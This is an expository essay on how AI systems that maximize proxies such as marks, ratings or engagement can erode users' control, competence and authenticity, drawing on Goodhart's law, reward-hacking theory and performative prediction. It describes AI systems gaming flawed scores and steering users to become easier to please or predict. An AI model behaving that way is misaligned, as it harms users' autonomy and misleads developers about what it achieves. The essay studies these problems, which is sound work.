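# When maximizing a proxy and preserving human autonomy come apart over time

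## The measure, the value it omits and the people it changes

Maximizing a proxy conflicts with preserving human autonomy when an AI system keeps improving the number its developers judge it by while the people who use it lose some of their ability to govern their own lives. The number might be clicks, star ratings, minutes spent or tasks completed. Developers use such numbers because nobody knows how to write down everything they want from a system in a form that training can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the gaps in the science and says that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend, as when a company wants a product that gives accurate and helpful answers but trains the model to predict the next word of a text.

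Incomplete scores are a long-standing and common problem. The problem gets harder when a system acts on the same people repeatedly, because each round can slightly change how skilled they are, how much they trust and what they want. Their changed behaviour then produces the next round of scores.

### A homework assistant

Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI homework assistant. The company behind it scores each version on the marks teachers give the homework and the rating the pupil leaves after each session. Neither measures what the pupil can do alone. A version that explains a method and waits for the pupil to try it may score well, but a version that writes out the whole solution may score better, since the homework is correct and the pupil finishes early. After one evening, the two versions probably leave the pupil about equally able to solve such a problem in an exam, but after a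 year, a pupil who was given the solutions would probably be less able to do so.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores that follow its actions, supplies a vocabulary for this. The assistant is the *agent*. Its *policy* is the rule that takes it from each situation to an action, for instance "if the pupil asks for the answer twice, give it". The *reward* is the number that follows an action, here some mixture of mark and rating. An agent that acts many times collects many rewards, and its objective has to weigh early ones against late ones. The usual way is to multiply each reward by a power of the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, and to look for the policy with the highest expected total:

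$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.5, a reward ten sessions away counts for about a thousandth of the same reward today. With γ = 0.99, it counts for about nine-tenths. The *horizon* is how far ahead the effects of an action count towards the objective, and it lengthens as γ approaches 1. A common rule of thumb puts it at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives 2 sessions for γ = 0.5 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Lengthening the horizon brings next month's pupil, whom a short horizon leaves out, into the calculation, but only as a source of that month's marks and ratings, which is not the same as caring about the pupil's future.

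The marks and ratings are the *proxy*, the measured quantity that developers train or select an agent to raise. The pupil's ability to work unaided is an *excluded value*, something people care about that the proxy does not measure. Actions that raise the score may raise or lower an excluded value, or leave it unchanged. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils and estimated that taking up generative AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores, the latter by about a fifth. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI in a supervised session did better on unaided tests, and still did better a week later. The first study covered months of free use and the second a single supervised session, and neither examined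 an assistant tuned on marks. Together they suggest only that whether AI helps or harms unaided performance cannot be predicted without knowing how people use the tool.

An *intervention* is an action by the agent that changes a person's later behaviour, wants, abilities or options. The term carries no blame, and it covers a good explanation as much as a ready-made answer. In *SHAPE*, a framework for judging the ethics of influence, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) define influence about as broadly, as one agent's action causing a change in another. They treat it as acceptable unless some further property, such as secrecy or the removal of options, makes it wrongful.

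An agent's best policy can include changing a person because the change improves its score. For example, if pupils who have stopped trying on their own leave better ratings, an assistant that discourages trying gets a better score. An agent has an *influence incentive* when every policy that is best for its objective changes the person, compared with the agent doing nothing. A pupil's skill can also fade from lack of practice, with no benefit to anyone or to the assistant's score. *By-product erosion* is the loss of an excluded value when the objective neither rewards nor penalizes that loss. *Reliance*, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the agent's advice, can grow in both cases, so growing reliance alone is not enough to tell which is happening.

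### Control, competence and authenticity

Autonomy is a person's self-government, but researchers agree on little beyond that. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers on human–computer interaction and found "autonomy" and "agency" used as vague umbrella terms for the feeling of having caused an event, material influence over a situation, and the sense that outcomes fit one's values. Few of the papers defined the terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites the lack of consensus as one reason the effects of AI on autonomy are hard to evaluate. Even explicit definitions divide autonomy differently. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), on machine-learning decision systems, uses authority, authenticity and agency. For examining what a proxy leaves out, it is more useful to divide autonomy into control, competence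 and authenticity, because an agent can damage each in a different way.

*Control* is what a person can still bring about whatever the agent does. It draws on freedom as non-domination, an idea the philosopher Philip Pettit revived from the republican tradition. On this view, someone who lives at another's mercy is unfree even if the other never interferes. A pupil who can hand in homework only through the assistant therefore has little control, however obliging the assistant is. Philosophers would often call this freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) generally uses "freedom" for the ability to act, on some accounts with enough power and resources to make one's desires effective, and "autonomy" for the independence and authenticity of the desires themselves. Counting control as part of autonomy thus widens the term. But if autonomy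 excluded control, an agent could close off every option a person had without reducing her "autonomy", and the term would miss what people fear from such systems.

*Competence* is what a person can do without the agent's help. It reflects the competency conditions in most theories of autonomy, such as rational thought and self-control. It also draws partly on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be rather than by how satisfied they say they are. The fit is imperfect because a capability can depend on tools, so a pupil with a reliable assistant might count as more capable than before. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) accept this for some skills. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing that matters if she writes better code with help. Sharma, McCain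 and colleagues (2026) make the same allowance for people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment in conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Establishing that competence has fallen therefore doesn't settle whether the fall is bad. For homework it is bad, because homework is meant to build the ability. Buijsman and colleagues also count skills that a person never acquires, which is probably the more common case for pupils.

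*Authenticity* is the degree to which a person's wants and judgments are their own and not the product of influence they would reject. On accounts that go back to Harry Frankfurt, a desire is mine if, on reflection, I want to be moved by it. The standard objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that whatever produced the desire may have produced the approval too. John Christman and Alfred Mele therefore look at the person's history, including how she came to have the desire. The objection is pressing when an agent influences people for months, because a pupil whom the assistant has accustomed to shortcuts may sincerely approve of them. The historical test handles this case better, but it leaves open whether what counts is the influence the pupil would have rejected in September or the influence she would reject in June, after months with the assistant.

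A person can lose control, competence or authenticity and keep the other two. If the school routes all submissions through the assistant, a pupil loses control while her skills and tastes stay the same. If she forgets how to factor an equation but can ask a teacher and switch the assistant off, she has lost competence but can still get the work done. Sharma and colleagues describe a case where only authenticity is lost. Someone who knows the facts about a forest that a developer wants to clear discusses it with an AI assistant and, under pressure she doesn't notice, drifts into a view about nature and the economy that is not hers. She understands the situation as well as ever. The three still depend on one another, because someone without the skill keeps control only as long as other help is available, and someone who no longer wants to work alone will eventually lose the ability.

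### Signs of divergence

A parent who complains that the assistant has started to work against the children could mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence.

She could mean that the best action for marks is now different from the best action for autonomy. Tonight, a full solution would earn more marks than a hint but do less for the pupil's ability. This claim is about the options open to the assistant, so it can be true before the assistant has done anything. The *divergence point* is the first time at which the best action for the proxy is no longer the best available action for autonomy.

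Or she could mean that her child is behind where he would otherwise have been. This compares him with the *baseline*, how the person would have developed without the agent. An excluded value can be below its baseline even while it rises. The boy gets better at algebra all year, but more slowly than he would have with pencil and paper. Strömberg and colleagues measured this kind of shortfall in exam results. They compared the change in scores among pupils who took up AI with the change among pupils who never did. Their estimate is therefore relative to a path that nobody observed directly, and it does not mean that the pupils knew a fifth less than when they started.

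The strongest complaint a parent can make is that her child can do less in June than he could in January. The value the measure omits has then fallen in absolute terms, and she can show this with two comparable tests and no other baseline.

These things happen at different times because ability changes gradually, as practice adds to it each week and forgetting takes some away. An assistant that hands over answers reduces practice, and the pupil falls behind the baseline as soon as a week adds less than an ordinary week would have. His ability declines only once a week adds less than forgetting removes. Because lessons at school continue, that may happen much later or never. The recommended actions, however, may have begun to differ on the first evening. The timing also depends on the test. In the data of Strömberg and colleagues, the shortfall in monthly exams reached its full size within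 six months, while the shortfall in entrance exams took about two years.

The order is not fixed either. Suppose ratings favour short explanations over thorough ones. The agent's best action for the proxy then differs from the best one for competence, but even a short explanation may be better than no help, so the pupil stays above his baseline throughout. If an unaided exam that counts towards the marks is coming up, real teaching is again best for both the marks and the pupil, but a boy who fell behind in the autumn is still behind. Over the summer holidays everyone forgets, so pupils whose assistant slows the forgetting are less able in September than in July, but still better off than they would have been without it. Someone who watched only for absolute decline would blame the assistant for this summer loss and overlook the far more worrying case of a whole class that keeps improving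 too slowly.

### Goodhart's law and what repetition adds

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Long tails, meaning that very large gaps are not so rare, favour the strong form.

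Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the *regressional* variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high values also selects for luck; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a rule linking wind speed to altitude fails above a certain layer of the atmosphere. In the *causal* variant, someone's action breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher alters grades without teaching anyone anything. In the *adversarial* variant, other agents exploit the measure for their own ends, like the people in colonial India who are said to have bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to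 an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect does not feel like Goodhart's subject. The second objection seems fair, because Goodhart wrote about a regularity that breaks, whereas selecting on a noisy measure leaves it as noisy as before.

The homework assistant begins as a causal case. When it writes the solution on a single evening, it raises the pupil's mark and leaves their ability about the same, much like the teacher with the altered grades. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of this manipulation, the measure becomes useless but the goal is unaffected. When the assistant writes the solution every evening, however, the missed practice also lowers the pupil's ability, which is the goal. Repeated use also changes the population being measured. The company trusted marks as a sign of ability because the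 two had gone together among pupils who did their own homework. By spring few such pupils may be left, and the company would be applying the old relationship to pupils whom its own product has changed.

Ratings have a further weakness because the pupil being taught also supplies the measurement. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, criticize the common picture of AI safety in which the system has no effect on human judgment. They describe a loop in which the AI affects what people intend, and what people intend sets the standard for the AI. Their conclusion that systems aligned with human intent converge on removing human agency is much stronger than the loop alone supports. Sharma and colleagues describe a milder form of the same dependence, in which someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in situations that reflect the distortion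 and so has fewer chances to notice it. A loop can also be helpful, since a pupil who has learned to recognize a bad explanation will rate it lower, which makes the rating a better measure of teaching than it was at the start.

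## When raising part of what people value lowers the whole

An incomplete score can do harm even if the people involved never change. Suppose the pupil has one free hour this evening, and time spent polishing the assistant's solution leaves her less time to work on the problem herself. Even if her skills, her tastes and the way she rates the session stay the same, she can lose out, because the score counts the polished solution but not her own work. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of loss mathematically.

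### A world with limited resources

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. The true utility *U* and a cost function *C* both rise whenever one feature rises and the others stay fixed. The agent can reach only states where *C* is within a fixed limit, and each feature has a lower bound. A person gives the agent a proxy that rises with some of the features and doesn't depend on the rest, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *unmentioned*. The agent then changes the state step by step until the proxy is as high as the limits allow.

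Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents the user's limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

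In an invented example, revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no feature can fall below 0. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total rises from 16 to 20, where all four features are at 5. It then falls to about 14, with revenue and quality at roughly 7 each and the other two at 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the same rise and fall, and found an eventual loss whichever two features they put into the proxy.

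Their first theorem explains why the omitted features fare so badly. If the process settles at a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. The proof works by exchange. Suppose the process has settled at a state *s\** in which some unmentioned feature *k* is still above its lower bound. Lower *k* by a small amount ε. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on *k*, but the cost falls. That saving leaves room to raise some feature *j* that the proxy does count by a small amount δ. The result is a new state,

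$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j,$$

where *e* with a subscript stands for one unit of that feature. The new state is within the cost limit and has a higher proxy value than *s\**. So *s\** was not the best state for the proxy, and the process cannot have settled there.

The argument requires only that giving up some of *k* frees something that *j* can use. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same mechanism in terms of compression. A flawed scorer may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

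Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an omitted feature reaching its minimum is not necessarily a disaster. Their second theorem gives a condition under which it can be. Choose any level of utility and take all the states that are within the resource limit and at least that good, ignoring the features' lower bounds. The condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, is that this set is always closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that exceeds the resource limit or is worse than the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome, provided the lower bound of an unmentioned feature is low enough. Compactness typically holds because of diminishing returns. Early trades between features may be worthwhile, but each further unit of a favoured feature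 adds less utility relative to what is given up for it.

### The starting point and the floor

The philosopher Sven Neth doubts that Compactness identifies the cases people worry about. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example with two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. The true utility is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below 0, and the cost limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

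Each further unit of a feature therefore uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state within the budget has about 3.32 of each feature, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes *x* alone ends with *y* at 0 and *x* at about 4.25, for a total of about 4.25.

Whether that counts as harm depends on where the agent began. With the same agent, proxy and final state, utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent starts at (3, 3) but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2).

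The route the agent takes matters too. Suppose it uses up spare resources before it sacrifices anything. Starting from (2, 2), it can raise *x* to 4 without touching *y*, which brings the total to 6. It then gives up both units of *y* to gain another quarter of a unit of *x*, and the total falls to 4.25. Someone who compared only the beginning with the end would see a small gain and miss that most of the earlier gain had been lost.

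The lower bound on *y* matters just as much. If *y* could fall to −5, the total would end at about −0.7 from either starting point. If something the agent couldn't change kept *y* at 2 or above, the process would stop at (4, 2) with a total of 6, and even a person who began at (3, 3) would lose nothing.

Neth's first objection to Compactness is that the condition is too weak to guarantee harm. The example satisfies it, yet the agent leaves the person who starts at (2, 2) better off. The theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough, and the actual bound may not be.

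Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. If utility cannot fall below some level, then every feasible state is at least that good, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the lower bounds are ignored. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with an S-shaped function of the same sum, which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states the same way, and the agent still drives *y* to 0, but Compactness fails. The theorem still holds, since outcomes can get arbitrarily bad only if utility has no lower limit. But the objection counts against using Compactness to explain ordinary harm, which can be serious without being unlimited.

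Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds when every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy brings all unmentioned features to their minimum, so under Minimal Balance it cannot lead to the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds when some unmentioned feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. In that case, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

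The two-feature example satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state contains plenty of *y*. Whether it satisfies Actual Balance depends on the starting state. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), since no state without *y* is worth more than 4.25, but fails at (2, 2). Neth calculates that maximizing *x* yields about 2.4 fewer units of utility than the best feasible state. Compared with the starting state, it loses 1.75 units from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2). Finding and maximizing the true utility would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.4 units of utility.

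Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem already establishes that the omitted feature will end at its minimum, so the condition adds only that this would be worse than the present. It is still useful for identifying what someone would have to find out: how much of the omitted value people have today, and whether any gain in the measured values could make up for losing all of it. Neth defends the condition by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, which is plausible for many things but has to be checked case by case. Both conditions also concern the long run. They don't specify when the proxy becomes harmful, and an agent whose developers stop it early may never reach that point.

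### Effort on work that nobody measures

Economists found a similar problem when studying pay. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020) describes the standard model, in which an employer rewards a worker for a single output, such as the yield of a farm. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker with several tasks. A bonus for the tasks that the employer can measure then draws effort away from the others, so a weaker incentive can be better than a strong one that covers only part of the job. This helps explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses, a practice that looks odd in the standard model.

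Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to AI systems. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight:

- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for a measured dimension,
- (1 − λ)*w* for an unmeasured one.

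Here *w* is how much people value the dimension and *r* is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score, rather than the developers' own objective, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than would be best for people, and that this lowers overall quality.

Suppose an agent divides 60 minutes between two dimensions that people value equally, and quality in each grows with the square root of effort. Only one dimension is measured, and its reward weight equals its true value. The ideal split is 30 minutes each. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 48 minutes on the measured dimension and 12 on the other. With λ at 0.9, the unmeasured dimension gets little more than half a minute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent corresponds to the limiting case in which λ is 1 and only the score matters.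 Training that gives a system some concern for the omitted value would therefore reduce this imbalance, although in this model it never removes it entirely.

The paper's conclusion depends largely on two specific assumptions, that effort on one dimension contributes nothing to another and that the weights have the form above, though the paper presents it as following from a few axioms that no alignment researcher should deny. The paper also compares the outcome with the best possible division of effort. This establishes the kind of shortfall that Minimal Balance describes, but not whether anyone ends up worse off than before.

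Wang and Huang add that the problem grows as developers give an agent more tools. An agent can use each tool well or badly, and the same is true of each pair of tools used together. If every pair matters, evaluators have at least 55 things to check with 10 tools and at least 210 with 20. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share they check shrinks towards zero. This is a reason to expect more omissions, but many of them may involve pairs of tools whose interactions hardly affect anybody.

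### Proxies that can never mislead

Some incomplete proxies are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true objective *hackable* if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true value.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because any plan with a higher proxy value cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, which makes up for any loss in the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Omitting rooms is safe here when their combined value can never outweigh a difference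 in the rooms the proxy counts.

The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.5 under both the proxy and the true objective. A policy that always cleans the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy but has a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomized policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help. But with a finite list of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective.

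Almost any score that leaves out autonomy is therefore hackable. But we can infer little from this about whether a particular assistant will do harm, because a score counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. They also point to cases in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed, so early gains in both are weak evidence of safety.

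*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical definition. It starts with proxies that correlate with the true reward under an ordinary reference policy, as higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes in normal driving. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Like Actual Balance, this definition depends on whether optimization leaves people worse off than an existing alternative would. If the reference is life without the agent, being worse off in this sense is close to falling below one's baseline.

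### When autonomy competes with the score

Based on the exchange argument, one possible test for each part of autonomy is whether giving up a little of it would free something that can be used to raise the score.

For competence, the scarce resource is usually time. Suppose the pupil has *T* minutes, spends *a* of them on her own attempt and the rest on polishing the assistant's solution. Let each minute of polishing add *p* to the score and each minute of her own work add *q*. The score is then

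$$p(T - a) + qa = pT + (q - p)a.$$

If a minute of practice alone adds more to the score than a minute of polishing (*q* > *p*), the best plan for the score is to let her work alone for the whole hour. If polishing adds more, the best plan for the score leaves her no time alone, and it is no longer the best plan for her competence, assuming that working alone builds her ability. That may not hold for a pupil who is completely stuck, who may learn more from an explanation than from another half-hour alone. Counting an unaided exam towards the mark raises *q*. The straight lines exaggerate the jump from all to nothing. With diminishing returns, the best plan for the score would usually leave her some practice, though perhaps too little.

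Wang and Huang recognize that effort put into a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one. They state, without proof, that such links weaken the distortion but do not eliminate it if some unmeasured qualities are imperfectly linked to the measured ones. That may be right for a system as a whole, but for a single value such as the pupil's competence, the conflict can disappear, as it does here when *q* is larger than *p*.

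Authenticity competes mainly for attention. A news feed has only so many places near the top, so an article that a reader would be glad on reflection to have read may displace one she is more likely to click. There is no trade-off if she clicks on the articles she would endorse anyway. An assistant faces a similar choice when it decides whether to include the best argument against its own advice. The argument helps the user form her own judgment, but it makes the answer longer, and some users will rate a longer answer lower.

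Giving pupils control often does not lower the company's score. A button that lets a pupil download her work and take it to another service uses none of her hour, and removing it would free at most some of the programmers' time. The theorem assumes that every feature uses some limited resource. If the button uses none, removing it frees nothing that could improve marks and ratings, so a score based on those gives the company no reason to keep the button or to remove it. If the company instead scored its assistant on how many pupils return each month, the button itself might lower the score. The model does not cover this direct conflict, because it assumes that unmentioned features never affect the proxy.

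Even where a pupil's marks and ability to work alone compete, both may rise at first. An assistant that corrects a wrong formula in its explanations improves the mark and helps the pupil work alone. Such gains correspond to the spare resources in Neth's example, and the conflict begins when these gains run out.

The effect then depends on where each pupil starts. A girl who does her homework carefully every evening has a lot of practice to lose, like the person at (3, 3). A boy who gave up on homework months ago has very little, and reading a finished solution may be the most mathematics he does all day. The same assistant could leave her worse off and him slightly better off, while the class average hardly moves. Lessons at school put a floor under how much both of them practise, whatever the assistant does.

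Neth's conditions have an advantage for a value as contested as autonomy, because Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and even that ranking may be incomplete. People don't have to say how many marks an hour of independent work is worth, which many would refuse to do. A parent and a teacher who disagree about every small tradeoff can still agree that no improvement in marks would make up for a child never working anything out alone.

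### What stays fixed

This model does not include the pupil's history. If the assistant takes away forty minutes of practice and a new version restores them, the state and its value return to what they were. The model does not represent skills that take a term to rebuild. Wang and Huang's agent likewise divides its effort only once, and they leave repeated interaction to future work. Real competence depends on past practice, so how long an agent has favoured the score can matter as much as how strongly.

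The proxy is fixed as well. In both models, an agent can raise its score only by moving resources towards whatever the score counts, not by making people easier to please, as happens when pupils who have stopped trying on their own give better ratings. Even when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person replace the proxy at regular intervals, her utility function stays the same, so she judges each replacement by the same standard.

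## How training finds actions that change the people being measured

Real users change, unlike the people in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and a system can change them without anyone planning it. Developers release a version, people respond to it, and the developers use those responses to train or choose the next version. If an earlier version changed people in ways that lead to better scores, this process can favour the actions that changed them.

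One round for the homework assistant might begin in September, when the company releases a version trained on last year's sessions. Some pupils stop attempting problems before they ask for help. By October the log is full of sessions with pupils who behave differently from last year's and give different ratings. The company either retrains the assistant on the new log or runs two candidate versions side by side and keeps the one with the higher ratings. In November the pupils get the resulting version and respond to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions about people, describes the same cycle. The cycle occurs only if someone sees or acts on the predictions, so the review goes too far when it claims that the cycle occurs whenever a model's predictions concern people.

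### Retraining on people who react

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) describe this loop mathematically. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a borrower to default, for example, charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point *z*. The *performative risk* is the model's expected loss on the data that it brings about itself:

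$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

An example that Perdomo and colleagues state in terms of a biased coin shows how the two differ. Suppose a video platform predicts whether viewers will finish a football video. Left alone, 60% of fans finish it and 40% of other viewers do. But the prediction pulls behaviour towards itself, perhaps because the platform gives a video more prominence when it expects the viewer to finish. If the platform predicts 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for the others, the actual rates become

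$$0.6 + 0.3\,\theta \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 - 0.3\,\theta.$$

The platform begins by predicting that each fan has a 60% chance of finishing, and 63% of them finish. It retrains and predicts 63%, and now 63.9% finish. After a few more rounds, prediction and outcome agree at about 64.3%, which is the stable point. The optimal model predicts 75%. Only 67.5% of fans then finish, so the prediction is 7.5 points too high, but the average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 at the stable point. The error is lower because behaviour further from fifty-fifty is easier to predict. The platform therefore minimizes its error by exaggerating the difference between the two groups, which makes the fans watch more football and everyone else watch less.

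Retraining settles down only if people do not react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues prove this with three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution of data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature *m* describes how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If ε < *m*/β, there is exactly one stable point θ\*, and every round of retraining brings the model closer to it:

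$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta^*\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{m}\,\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|.$$

In the video example, each round removes 70% of the remaining distance. Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives a more familiar case, in which a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the fastest road until it is no longer the fastest.

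The platform may find convergence reassuring, but it can learn little from it about the viewers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, liken stable points to echo chambers because the data a company collects there never count against its model, even if a better model exists. In the video example, each retraining step only fitted the model to the latest data, but the viewers still changed, and at the stable point 64.3% of fans finish the video instead of 60%.

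With the distribution map, the same model also always produces the same behaviour, whatever people went through before. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss a *stateful* version, in which the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the model. Loan applicants, for instance, can adjust their finances only a little at a time. This version fits abilities and habits better, but there is little data to calibrate it with. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of models, and researchers instead add an invented reaction to existing data or invent all of the data.

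Measuring such reactions is difficult. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well a model's performance on a sample carries over to the whole population when both react to the model. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population defies them. Ratings from pupils who already use the assistant could then badly mislead the homework company about everyone else.

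### Better predictions and more predictable people

A lower performative risk can come from a model that fits people better or from people who have become easier to fit. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it, and write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of θ on data from D. Then

$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

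Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improvement in the first term *learning*, because that term measures how well the candidate fits people as they are now. They call improvement in the bracket *steering*, because the bracket measures what the candidate gains or loses from people changing in response to it.

Suppose the video platform is still using its first model, under which 63% of fans finish, and is considering two replacements.

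| Prediction for fans | Squared error on recorded data | Squared error after viewers respond |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| 75% | 0.248 | 0.225 |

A developer who tests both models on recorded data will choose the accurate one. But the exaggerated one will win an A/B test, in which the developer releases each model to a random group of viewers, waits for them to respond and compares the errors. Companies run such tests routinely. The exaggerated model wins because it changes viewers more, but nobody involved has to know that.

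Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, ask how much a company can gain in this way. They define performative power as the largest average change in people's data that the company could cause by any action open to it:

$$P = \sup_{f} \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\,\big[\text{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big].$$

Here *U* is the set of people, *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s current data, and *z_f*(*u*) is what the data would be if the company took action *f*. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company that trains only on past data does worse than the performative optimum by at most 4*LP*, where *L* limits how quickly the loss can change with the data and *P* is the company's power over its users. When *P* is close to zero, the company therefore has almost nothing to gain from steering them.

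In their simple market model, a company has the most power when it is the only one and can tailor its decisions to each person, and it has none when two companies offer interchangeable services. A school that gives every pupil the same personalized assistant is closer to the monopoly. But the feedback continues even with competition. Hardt and colleagues also show that when very many small companies share a population, each does about as well by taking people as they are as by trying to change them, and the market approaches a stable point. In the video example, fans would still end up at 64.3%.

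Performative power also depends on which data someone chooses to measure. A company could have little power over its ratings but a lot over what pupils can do in an exam. The bound would then correctly imply that steering hardly improves the ratings, but it would imply nothing about the exam.

### A selection loop around a short-sighted learner

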